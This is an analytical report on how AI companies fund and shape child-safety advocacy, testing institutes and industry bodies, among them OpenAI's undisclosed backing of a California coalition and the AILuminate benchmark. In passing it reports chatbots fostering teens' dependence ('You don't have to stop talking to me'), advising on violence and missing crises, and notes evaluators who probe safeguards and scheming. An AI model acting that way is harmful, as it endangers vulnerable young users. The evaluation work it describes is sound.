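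A determined reader could still have connected the coalition to OpenAI. California campaign committees must register with the state and name their responsible officers. The coalition's name also nearly matched that of a measure OpenAI had publicly backed in January. At least one broadcaster mentioned the company. *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' summary of an NBC Bay Area report, states that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition. This misleadingly suggested that the company was new to a group its own lawyers had formed.

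According to the Standard, OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI* notes that nobody has established how much money the coalition received. The $10 million was a pledge to the campaign for the ballot measure, which the allies shelved before the coalition launched.

Two of the 14 member organisations resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, and a third first heard of it when the Standard called. The other 11 may have known already, or may not have minded. The leader of one non-profit, speaking anonymously, did not accuse the campaign of lying but called its emails "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out before signing anything and declined to join. He said he did not want OpenAI to write the rules for how it deals with children. The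 omission affected the coalition's membership, because at least three organisations decided differently once they knew who the sponsor was.

OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's questions about the coalition before the article appeared. In January, Lehane and Steyer defended the alliance and the policy, but did not address what the emails left out.

### Objections to the measure

Some critics objected to the measure itself. The day after the coalition launched, a separate alliance of child-safety, civil society and technology policy groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure, which it had only put on hold. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, said the measure offered protections that were too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had by then sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT,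 so such a limit could have been worth a great deal to the company.

The scope of "severe harm" mattered for a similar reason. If the term covered only physical injury, for instance, a company could have reported a low likelihood of severe harm while its product left many children anxious or dependent on it. Children Now, a Californian advocacy group, later complained of "numerous loopholes, partial protections" and serious limits on enforcement.

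Such flaws would have been hard to correct because the measure would have amended the state constitution. Padilla welcomed the alliance in January but warned that a constitutional amendment would set an unnecessarily high bar for later changes. Proposing an amendment also made the campaign more expensive, because it needed about 875,000 signatures to reach the ballot. Jefferson Public Radio gives the figure as 546,651, but that is the threshold for an ordinary statute.

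Gizmodo and Zukas raise another possible motive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, a company that sells a biometric age-verification product, and a law requiring age checks could bring it customers. The conflict of interest is real, but it is weak evidence of why OpenAI backed the measure. The measure called for technology that estimates a user's age range. Many companies can supply that technology, and it does not require biometric identification. OpenAI had a more direct interest in the rules for its own chatbot.

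### From the ballot measure to Adam's Law

The measure never reached voters. Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, took over its main elements. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, both bills were meant to build on the framework the measure had proposed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), written for a hearing in April, does not list OpenAI, Common Sense Media or the coalition among the bill's supporters. By July, Common Sense Media had been added to the list, but OpenAI and the coalition had not. The coalition was set up to win endorsements and then redirected at the Legislature, but it left little trace on the bill's public record.

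TechNet, a trade association that has announced OpenAI as a member, opposed SB 1119 unless amended. Among other things, it objected to mandatory independent audits, which it said were costly, exposed proprietary information and did not necessarily make products safer. OpenAI had promised $10 million for a ballot measure that included such audits. A trade association does not speak for every member on every point, but a legislator who wanted to know OpenAI's position on audits could have got opposite answers from its ballot campaign and its trade association.

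OpenAI endorsed the popular bill on 28 August, when Newsom was about to decide on it, in a letter to him titled *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). It supported the audits, the age checks and the limits on advertising. It also claimed the leading role for itself, saying that the bill built on its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". In January, however, Common Sense Media had been the author and OpenAI the supporter, and the February emails had credited only Common Sense Media.

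Newsom approved SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, gives it the short title "Adam's Law", and most of its duties begin in July 2027. It answers several of the critics' complaints:

- A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue the company, as can a parent on the child's behalf.
- The harms a company must assess include severe psychological or emotional harm that it could reasonably foresee, as well as physical and financial harm.
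- The law is an ordinary statute, which the Legislature can amend.

It is also stricter in places than the January announcement. By default, a child may use a chatbot for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Companies must undergo independent child-safety audits, although the attorney general can obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. A company can rely on age information from a phone's operating system or app store, or skip age checks and treat every user as a child, so it does not have to buy a product like World's.

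OpenAI also got some of what it wanted. Under the version the Assembly committee analysed in July, chatbots would have deleted a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. The final law turns off long-term memory by default but lets users aged 16 and over return to stored conversations, provided the company does not use them to build a lasting profile. In its letter, OpenAI praised the lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses of memory". The record does not show whether the lawmakers made the change at the company's request.

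### Build American AI

Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI paid in the California case, but there is a dispute over whether it funded Build American AI, a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors. Build American AI belongs to the network of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, wrote in a text message in May 2026 that four entities funded his project, including OpenAI. He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with the two men who run Leading the Future and not with him. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money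 from OpenAI, and that those two men alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it, and that Lehane had given advice when the super PAC was starting up but had no current role. Leamer may have been treating Brockman's personal donation as the company's, which would explain why he named OpenAI but would less easily explain his remark about corporate funders having a say. On 1 June OpenAI said in a post that groups campaigning on AI should not use astroturfing. Days later Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on the social network X. The accounts are evidence of deception by a contractor, but they do not settle who funds the organisation.

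### Was the coalition a front group?

Futurism calls the coalition a front group. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, looked at the coalition's website and told the Standard that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". Whether the coalition was also a front group, as defined earlier, depends on who funded or directed it, whether it claimed to be independent, and what it disclosed.

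The coalition most clearly meets the funding part of that definition, since the Standard found no other source of money. There is less evidence that OpenAI directed the coalition. OpenAI's lawyers formed the committee, which gave the company control at the start, but no published account shows who drafted the policy principles or approved the emails. The definition requires only funding or direction, so the coalition meets it on this point despite that gap. The coalition also presented itself as independent. The March emails described a community-led effort, and the website listed non-profits without showing a company behind them.

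Disclosure is the hardest part to judge, because it varied with the audience. Anyone who read the news on 9 January could learn that OpenAI backed the measure. Groups that received the February emails could learn it from the small print, which disclosed the backing but not plainly. Groups that received only the March emails could learn it only by investigating for themselves. The label therefore fits the coalition as it operated in March. The February outreach is borderline, and the January alliance does not qualify.

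The coalition lacked some features of the worst astroturf campaigns. Its member organisations were real, and the Standard itself called the policy principles "vague but fairly uncontroversial", so the groups were not tricked into endorsing something that harmed the children they work for. The astroturf label also does not apply to Common Sense Media, which existed long before the alliance and had fought OpenAI over the vetoed bill. It kept criticising the company afterwards, and in October its testing institute rated the teenage version of ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk", according to Safe on Social's *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026).

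The coalition could have avoided the charge of concealment with one sentence in its March emails saying that OpenAI paid for the campaign. Golin would still have declined to join, because he objected to OpenAI having any role in shaping the rules.

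## The Youth AI Safety Institute and its industry funders

Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026, about four months after it announced its ballot alliance with OpenAI. The institute tests AI products that children use, gives each one a risk rating and publishes the results for parents. *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* (Duffy, 2026) reported a starting budget of $20 million a year and described the institute as both "industry-backed" and "independent".

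The institute also plans to write safety standards for children's AI and to build open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. Its staff compare this with crash-testing cars. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, credits the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety with spurring carmakers to build safer vehicles. Bruce Reed heads AI work at Common Sense Media and was a deputy chief of staff in the Biden White House. His comparison fits the testing better than the funding. Insurers, who pay out when people crash, fund the highway institute, so they have reason to want accurate ratings. AI developers are helping to pay for tests of their own products, and a bad rating could drive away their customers.

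### Who runs the institute and who pays for it

No developer founded the institute. Robbie Torney leads its standards and evaluations. It had no permanent executive director until September, when Tom Siegel, who founded Google's trust and safety team, took the post. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google safety chief warns AI could harm children more than social* reports that in the week he announced the move, Siegel said Anthropic and OpenAI, which both fund the institute, could do more to keep underage children off their chatbots. His criticism is some evidence that he was not chosen to please them.

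The institute's advisers include paediatricians, a computer scientist and John Giannandrea, who used to run AI strategy at Apple. Their chair is Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general who sits on Common Sense Media's board. Common Sense Media bars current employees and affiliates of funders or partner organisations from serving as advisers, but it announced no equivalent rule for staff. According to Duffy, Common Sense Media recruited the first advisers to oversee the institute. It has not published who will appoint or remove advisers, or whether advisers can overrule the staff on a rating.

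At the launch, Common Sense Media named Anthropic, Pinterest, the OpenAI Foundation (which controls OpenAI) and six philanthropic donors as funders. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *We're crash-testing AI* now lists eight philanthropic donors, and the additions include the Hewlett Foundation and the Bezos Family Foundation. In support of the institute's claim of editorial independence, Reed told Tech Policy Press that the companies "have no say in the tests and the results".

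Neither list includes the amount of each gift, how long it lasts or what happens when it runs out. If the three industry funders each give $1 million a year, they supply 15% of the budget, and the institute could carry on without them. If they each give $5 million a year, they supply 75%, and losing them would close most of the institute. Both cases fit what Common Sense Media has published. Renewal dates also matter, because a grant that expires a month after a harsh rating puts more pressure on the staff than one with four years left.

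### How the institute produces a rating

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how staff assess a company's AI product. They first ask the company for information, and continue whether or not it replies. They then list the product's features and write a test plan. Testers pose as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers, and often repeat a prompt because a chatbot's answers can vary.

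The staff score the product on eight principles, which cover safety, effectiveness, fairness, human oversight, human connection, trustworthiness, privacy and accountability. Within these they pay special attention to "Red Lines", harms that could kill a child or do irreversible damage. There are currently five:

- facilitating suicide or self-harm;
- facilitating sexual exploitation or grooming;
- helping a child get or use dangerous substances;
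- reinforcing delusional beliefs;
- facilitating disordered eating.

Staff set the overall rating with a risk grid rather than by averaging the eight scores. They judge how severe each harm would be and how likely it is, then look up the combination in the grid, which runs from minimal to unacceptable risk. A "severe" harm makes a product unacceptable unless the harm is unlikely. Lower down the grid, small differences in judgement can change the rating. A harm that happens occasionally produces a moderate rating if reviewers call its consequences "considerable", but a high one if they call them "significant". The institute says its ratings reflect judgement, not a formula.

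The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compared ChatGPT's responses before and after OpenAI launched a teenage mode in August 2026, using more than 4,000 prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for crisis help. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, ChatGPT offered a hotline, a health professional or a general medical resource in 77% of those 201 cases before the launch and 74% after it. The institute's threshold was 95%. ChatGPT generally refused to describe methods of self-harm or take part in sexual roleplay, but the missed crises were enough for the institute to rate it Unacceptable.

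The institute sends its findings to the company before publication, and the company may point out factual errors. In this case, testers opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI objected that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can reach the parent. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer. It printed OpenAI's objection and kept its conclusion.

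The exchange is good evidence that OpenAI could not veto a finding. It also weakens the finding, because an account linked for under three hours could not have triggered an alert, and the institute did not say how many such accounts there were.

Torney concedes other limits in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*. A researcher with a test account is not a teenager, a full assessment can take weeks, and a scoring guide may be one team's untested judgement. The institute is working with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on better methods. It did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed in the ChatGPT for Teens assessment, so outsiders have no measure of how much the result depends on who did the scoring.

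### The ratings beside the funder list

Common Sense Media was rating chatbots well before it named the institute's funders. Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reported that it had judged Claude a "minimal risk", and Common Sense Media's *Claude* (2026) raised that to moderate. ChatGPT's rating also worsened, from the "moderate risk" mentioned in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* to high risk for the version that included ChatGPT-5 (Common Sense Media, 2025). The Youth AI Safety Institute's homepage gives dates for xAI's chatbot Grok and Google's search engine, but Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists the schools version of Google's Gemini without a date.

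| Date | Product (maker) | Rating | Funder link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude (Anthropic) | Minimal | Yes |
| 23 October 2025 | ChatGPT, including ChatGPT-5 (OpenAI) | High | Yes |
| 22 January 2026 | Grok (xAI) | Unacceptable | No |
| 25 March 2026 | Claude (Anthropic) | Moderate | Yes |
| By 21 May 2026 | Gemini for schools (Google) | High | No |
| 14 July 2026 | AI features in Google Search (Google) | Unacceptable | No |
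| October 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI) | Unacceptable | Yes |

Claude, a funder's product, has the mildest current rating in the table, and Common Sense Media issued that rating six weeks before it named Anthropic as a funder. This could raise suspicion of favouritism, but Common Sense Media did not say at the launch when funding talks began, so the rating may or may not predate them. There may also be an innocent explanation, since Anthropic makes Claude for adults, whereas Google sells Gemini to schools. The March rating was also worse than the one Claude had in 2024.

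There are too few ratings to settle the matter. Of ChatGPT-5, Claude, Grok and Gemini's school product, two come from companies linked to funders. Even if those two had both been rated safer than the other two, a random ordering would produce that result one time in six. In fact, ChatGPT-5 tied with Gemini. The products also differ too much for a gap between their ratings to reveal much about the raters.

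Only two ratings in the table clearly came after the launch, and both were the worst available. One went to Google, which is not a funder, and the other to OpenAI, whose parent foundation is. The institute also called on OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. This is strong evidence that the foundation's gift did not secure a favourable rating. It does not show that the institute became tougher on OpenAI, because the new rating merged two earlier assessments, one of which had already found ChatGPT an unacceptable risk when teenagers used it for mental health support.

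A better comparison would run the same test on several companies' chatbots. Before the institute existed, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found all four unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. Neither Google nor Meta is on the institute's list of funders. If the institute repeated the test and published a score for each chatbot, readers could see whether the funders' products had improved more than Google's and Meta's.

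They would still need to know why. Suppose the funders' chatbots now missed 15% of crises and the others 30%. Anthropic and OpenAI might have fixed their products, or the institute might have graded them leniently. An outside team could score the same transcripts without knowing which chatbot had written each one. If that team also found 15% and 30%, lenient grading would not explain the gap.

### Which harms and remedies the standards cover

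Blind marking would not reveal a bias in the choice of tests, and comparing funders with other companies would not reveal an omission that suits every AI company. These risks matter most for the Red Lines, because one failure can decide a rating and developers may adopt the institute's tests as targets.

The institute's Red Lines do not include violence against other people. Duffy mentions a CNN investigation in which chatbots advised teenage test accounts on how to commit violence. Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* names violence against others among the harms that OpenAI's child-safety plan fails to address. The institute does ask, under its general safety principle, whether a product gives instructions for hurting people, and it says it will add more Red Lines. Until it adds one for violence, a product that fails on violence is less certain to receive the worst rating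 than one that fails to recognise an eating disorder.

The institute also chose to assess "the impact to kids today, not on potential future harms". That keeps its work practical, and other evaluators already study catastrophic risks. But a test that lasts a few weeks cannot show how years of chatbot use affect a child's learning or friendships. Reed has said the institute will study the long-term effects on education. The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens did not cover voice mode, image generation or group chats.

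Nothing published suggests that the institute avoids subjects awkward for its funders. It criticised OpenAI for training its models on teenagers' conversations by default and for making no binding promise to keep advertising away from them, both of which bear on the company's income. It also found that the chatbot still talked like a friend. The chatbot told one tester, whose friends worried about how much time the tester spent with it, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

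Its remedies are narrower, and most of the recommendations to OpenAI are repairs, such as putting the time of the conversation in an alert to parents or removing a button that lets pupils skip to the answer. The first recommendation, to switch off teenagers' access until outsiders have verified the safeguards, goes much further, but OpenAI is free to ignore it. When Tech Policy Press asked whether the institute might call for bans in schools, Reed replied that it would leave advocacy to Common Sense Media. This division protects the testers from the charge of shaping results to suit a campaign. It also means that the companies are funding the part of the organisation that rates products and not, as far as anyone has disclosed, the part that lobbies for laws. However, a grant for testing may free other money within the organisation for lobbying.

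### The case for taking the money

Reed's defence is mostly about speed. He told Tech Policy Press that it would be "great if government did this", but that the current government was not in the mood and children were already using the products. Testing is also expensive because it takes weeks of work by people who can judge what a distressed teenager needs to hear. Parents would be better off with an institute that took some company money than with no institute, provided that its ratings were honest.

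Access is a weaker reason. Siegel said the institute's success would depend partly on whether companies cooperated, and Reed said it dealt with their top people. But the institute tests products through ordinary consumer accounts, which need no permission from the developer. In its report on ChatGPT for Teens, the institute asked OpenAI to give independent evaluators access before release and to share its internal test results, which suggests that the foundation's money had secured neither.

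Tech Policy Press put it to Reed that government safety institutes also work with industry but do not usually rely so much on its money. Reed pointed to Common Sense Media's 20-year record of rating films and technology, and to the companies that "yell" at it. That record is relevant, but it was built without this money, so it is limited evidence of how people will behave once they have it. In its statement on OpenAI's plan, Fairplay makes a different complaint, that technology companies profess a commitment to child safety to quiet public anger and then do not follow through. A company can win goodwill by funding the institute even if its own product gets a bad rating, and it can cite the institute as evidence that no regulator is needed.

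Philanthropists could remove the problem of industry funding by paying all of the institute's costs. Common Sense Media has not published the amounts its funders gave, so it is unclear whether the eight philanthropic funders on the list could replace the companies' money cheaply. Common Sense Media could answer much of the criticism by publishing the amount and length of each grant.

### OpenAI's pledge of November 2026

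OpenAI disclosed more about its next gift in this field. In *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, dated 12 November 2026, the company pledged $2 million, a tenth of the institute's annual budget, to a research network that belongs to the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) describes the coalition as a group of 18 states and several UN agencies, including UNICEF. Two months before the pledge, in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), OpenAI committed $5 million to independent research on teenagers.

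A charter that OpenAI signed governs the November pledge. OpenAI says that research teams keep control of their conclusions and that the findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. The promise to publish goes further than the institute's claim of editorial independence, because an institute with full control over publication may still shelve a result. Anyone can hold these researchers to their published commitment. States and UN agencies also act as intermediaries between the company and the researchers.

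The terms are less clear about who chooses the research questions. The charter contains a research programme, but OpenAI did not say who drew it up, how long the $2 million would last or what share of the network's budget it would provide. OpenAI said its contribution would support tools for measuring AI's "risks and opportunities" for children. In the same announcement, it said it looked forward to working with European policymakers on a planned EU Kids Act, so it may want to cite the network's findings when lobbying on the law.

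## Partnership on AI, MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum

Besides making grants, AI companies have founded non-profits that publish guidance and safety tests. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with human rights groups, universities and media organisations. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The Frontier Model Forum represents developers of the most capable models. Unlike the European committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act, none of them writes rules that a law relies on. Their influence depends on whether officials, buyers and journalists trust what they publish, so it matters how open each is about its ties to industry.

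| Organisation | Founding companies | Who governs | Who pays | How it describes itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google/DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft | Equal numbers of company and non-profit directors | Companies 53%, philanthropy 47% (2025) | Independent non-profit |
| MLCommons (2020) | Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia on the first board | First board also had one Harvard professor | Mostly member companies | Engineering consortium |
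| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Member companies | Member companies | Industry-supported non-profit |

### Seats and votes at the Partnership on AI

VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* says that a consortium of large technology companies founded the Partnership. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* credits a coalition of companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions, but adds that six non-profit directors were recruited to join the six companies on the board. This suggests that the companies came first and invited the others.

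The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. This gives the non-profits much more formal power than they would have on an advisory panel, but the rule classifies directors only by their organisations' legal form. In January 2017, Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) listed Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, among six people joining the board alongside a new director from Apple. These six appear to be the non-profit directors. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, so the appointment satisfied the rule, but it gave an AI developer one of the seats meant to balance the companies. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had left the board by the following year's tax filing.

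People from the founding companies also chaired the Partnership for most of its history. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a database entry built from tax filings, lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair every year from 2017 to 2023. Jerremy Holland, director of AI research at Apple, followed him. The post has since gone to Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC, a public broadcaster. In 2024 the directors still included employees of all six founding companies.

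The directors approve the strategy and decide which organisations may join as partners. They do not decide what individual projects conclude, which the Partnership says keeps them from dictating its recommendations. Partners contribute to the work but "never individually dictate" it. *Transparency and Governance* describes no vote for partners on who sits on the board or what the staff publish. A human rights group or company without a director on the board can therefore try to persuade people but has no formal means of blocking a report.

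Partnership on AI has described itself as a "multistakeholder nonprofit representing industry, civil society, and academia". "Representing" is a strong word, because those groups do not elect the board. According to *Partnership on AI*, a profile on the directory Village, the organisation also says it is "not a trade group or advocacy organization". That is fair with regard to its membership, and it fits the definition of a multi-stakeholder body better than that of an industry body, even though companies led its founding.

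### What the companies pay

The Partnership on AI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Each for-profit partner makes an annual charitable contribution. The Partnership says it treats its primary corporate funding as general operating support, which donors cannot earmark, so that no company can buy influence over a particular programme. In December 2024, however, it announced a fund with Microsoft to support a new group of AI experts, so at least one company appears to have also supported a specific activity.

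Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) puts the corporate share of revenue at 53%. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a $750,000 philanthropic grant to the organisation for a little over three years from 2025. Partnership on AI thanks its funders in the annual report but does not break down the 53% by company.

The tax filings give a partial idea of how concentrated the money is. American charities that want to avoid private foundation status can show that at least a third of their support comes from a broad public. For this test, a typical donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total over five years. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, works through the sum:

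- Total support from 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, so the cap for each donor was about $700,000.
- Gifts over those years came to $33.3 million, of which $15.0 million was above the cap.
- The remaining $18.4 million was 52% of total support, comfortably above one third.

The amounts that large donors gave beyond their first $700,000 made up 45% of the gifts. The calculation does not separate companies from foundations, so some of these donors may be philanthropists.

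The Partnership has also become more dependent on each year's donations. In 2017 and 2018 it took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million, which left it with net assets of $13.9 million. According to ProPublica, it spent more than it received in each of the next five years, and by the end of 2023 its net assets had fallen to $6.6 million, less than a year's spending. In 2024 it returned to surplus, receiving $9.0 million and spending $8.4 million.

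If companies had supplied 53% of the Partnership's 2024 revenue and then all stopped giving, it would lose about $4.8 million a year and, at the same level of spending, use up its net assets in less than two years. It could survive losing one company much more easily. The rule against earmarking does not protect it against such withdrawals.

### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were a first step that had to be matched with binding safeguards. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020.

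In its resignation letter, Access Now said that it had learned from its peers and enjoyed meeting them, but was leaving because it saw an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It also had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Finally, it said that members disagreed so radically that the resulting publications were of little use to it.

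The last complaint was about policy as much as procedure. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition without taking a position on its use. Access Now concluded that the Partnership's publications could never match its own position. It would probably have concluded the same about any organisation that needed companies and campaigners to agree.

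Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made some incremental changes, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership oversaw. She also cited the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have most impact and would not always be in the best position to take a stance.

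The Partnership did take sides on some issues, such as opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. But none of the six founding companies was known for selling those tools, whereas Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition. This contrast would be expected if the Partnership avoided positions that would cost its funders money. It also fits Lyons's explanation, since campaigners were already pressing for bans on facial recognition and may have needed the Partnership's help less. Two issues are too few to tell these explanations apart.

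Amazon and Microsoft announced pauses in sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during mass protests against racism. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members of the Partnership, had led or supported campaigns for bans in cities, state legislatures and Congress. On this issue, public pressure seems to have influenced the companies more than discussion inside the Partnership did, although membership had not stopped those groups from campaigning.

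### The Partnership's work since 2020

In much of its later work, the Partnership asks companies to explain what they do. Its framework for synthetic media (images, audio and video that AI generates or alters) sets out responsible practices, and 18 of the organisations that support it submitted case studies. Partnership on AI's *Annual report 24* (2025) counts 16 of these in that year's work and quotes OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who called the framework beneficial for working out shared challenges. The final round of case studies came from Google and two non-profits, Meedan and Code for Africa. Outsiders can use the case studies to compare how a large developer and a small non-profit handle similar problems, but they are not audits, because each organisation wrote about itself.

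In 2025 the Partnership also published guidance on consulting the people AI affects, guidelines on collecting demographic data and a progress report on how developers document their models. NIST, the American government's standards agency, cited the progress report. Another report found that AI companies' transparency efforts largely overlooked workers and recommended involving them.

The Partnership has also tried to strengthen its independence. It set up the SAIGE Council, a group of outside researchers, which its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, called fundamental to her commitment to independent guidance. The Partnership describes the council as an internal adviser, so the council may be able to warn staff about a weak or timid report, but it has no announced power to overrule anyone. In August 2025 the Partnership appointed three directors whose combined expertise included workers' rights.

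In October 2026 Partnership on AI announced eight new partners that work on mental health and well-being, along with a new programme on AI and psychological well-being. At a United Nations meeting on AI governance, Finlay, who heads the organisation, also presented two tools for judging whether organisations use AI responsibly. Partnership on AI has published guidance on good practice for years. According to a press release reposted by the radio station KBEW 98 Country, Finlay said that the field had enough principles but lacked "a verified, shared baseline of what good practice actually looks like".

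### How MLCommons grades chatbots

MLCommons began with speed tests for computer hardware. Chip makers had an interest in a shared test because buyers would not trust each company's own figures. The consortium's engineers drew up common rules for it. In 2023 MLCommons formed a working group to apply a similar approach to AI safety. The first participants included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as academics from Stanford, the University of Chicago and Eindhoven University of Technology.

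The group's benchmark, AILuminate, was released in December 2024. It tests a chatbot in four steps:

1. The benchmark defines 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and unqualified medical or legal advice. A written standard sets out which answers break the rules in each category.
2. MLCommons sends the chatbot about 12,000 prompts designed to draw out such answers.
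3. A set of AI models trained for the purpose judges whether each answer breaks the standard.
4. MLCommons compares the share of bad answers with that of a reference system built from small, openly available models, and converts the result into one of five grades.

A chatbot is graded "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many bad answers as the reference. It is graded "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many, and "Fair" or "Poor" if it does worse than "Good". The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% of its answers to be bad. If the reference gave bad answers to 4% of prompts, a chatbot that gave them to 3% would be graded "Good". It would still have given about 360 bad answers in the test, so buyers should not take the grade to mean that a chatbot is safe.

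According to MLCommons, developers could not see the official prompts before the launch tests or use the models that judged the answers. They can prepare with a separate set of practice prompts. This practice is more useful if it improves how a chatbot handles the hazard in general than if it only trains the chatbot to recognise the style of the test. Companies have their main opportunity to influence the results earlier, when their employees help decide what counts as a hazard and how strict the standard should be.

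No chatbot in the first round received Excellent. Versions of Anthropic's Claude received Very Good, and OpenAI's GPT-4o received Good. OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, received the only Poor grade. Members of the working group therefore did better than an outsider, but this is weak evidence of favouritism. The institute built OLMo for research and had not prepared it for public use as a company prepares a commercial chatbot. The hidden prompts and automated judging also left little room to adjust a particular company's score.

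### The Frontier Model Forum on outside testing

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. None of its members are civil society organisations, so it cannot claim their agreement as members. Its reports describe how member companies manage severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

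The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published in August of that year, covers tests and reviews by outsiders. It says that it mostly describes practices its members use or have considered, and does not set standards. The report divides the outsiders' work by its purpose:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work. The outsider may rerun tests, review their design or examine whether the results support the developer's conclusions.
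- Robustness testing applies the outsider's own methods or tries to break through the model's safeguards.
- Supplementation adds expertise that the developer lacks, for instance by having biologists design a test for the developer's internal use.

The developer decides when to bring in outside assessors. The report says developers engage them "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", depending on the model, its planned use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. It describes outside assessment as particularly valuable when a model is near or past a dangerous capability threshold, but does not require an assessment before release. It says open-ended tests work best on models that are close to release or already on sale. Once a model is on sale, a test can lead only to a fix, not a delayed release.

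Control over scope is more divided. In an open-ended assessment, the outsider chooses the methods, but the developer decides whether to commission the assessment, whom to ask and how much access to give. The report's examples of such outsiders are METR, a non-profit evaluator that declines developers' fees, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to provide only the minimum information necessary and to protect training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). It also allows sufficiently independent employees of the developer to carry out open-ended assessments, which is a loose use of the term "third-party".

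Suppose a developer's tests put a model just below the threshold for dangerous skill at AI research. The Forum suggests that having an outsider rerun the tests would be helpful. The developer could instead ask an outsider to review only the tests' design. Either could be described as a third-party assessment. A rerun might reveal that the score was wrong because the tests were run incorrectly, but the Forum acknowledges in its report that a design review cannot catch such mistakes.

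The report mentions confidentiality agreements and ways to share findings while protecting commercial secrets. It does not address whether an assessor may publish a critical finding over the developer's objection. It calls for sustainable funding but does not set rules on who should pay.

Even so, some of the report's points are awkward for the organisation's members. It says that training a model to behave well often changes it only superficially and leaves harmful capabilities accessible. It also warns reviewers about developers who select favourable data or treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

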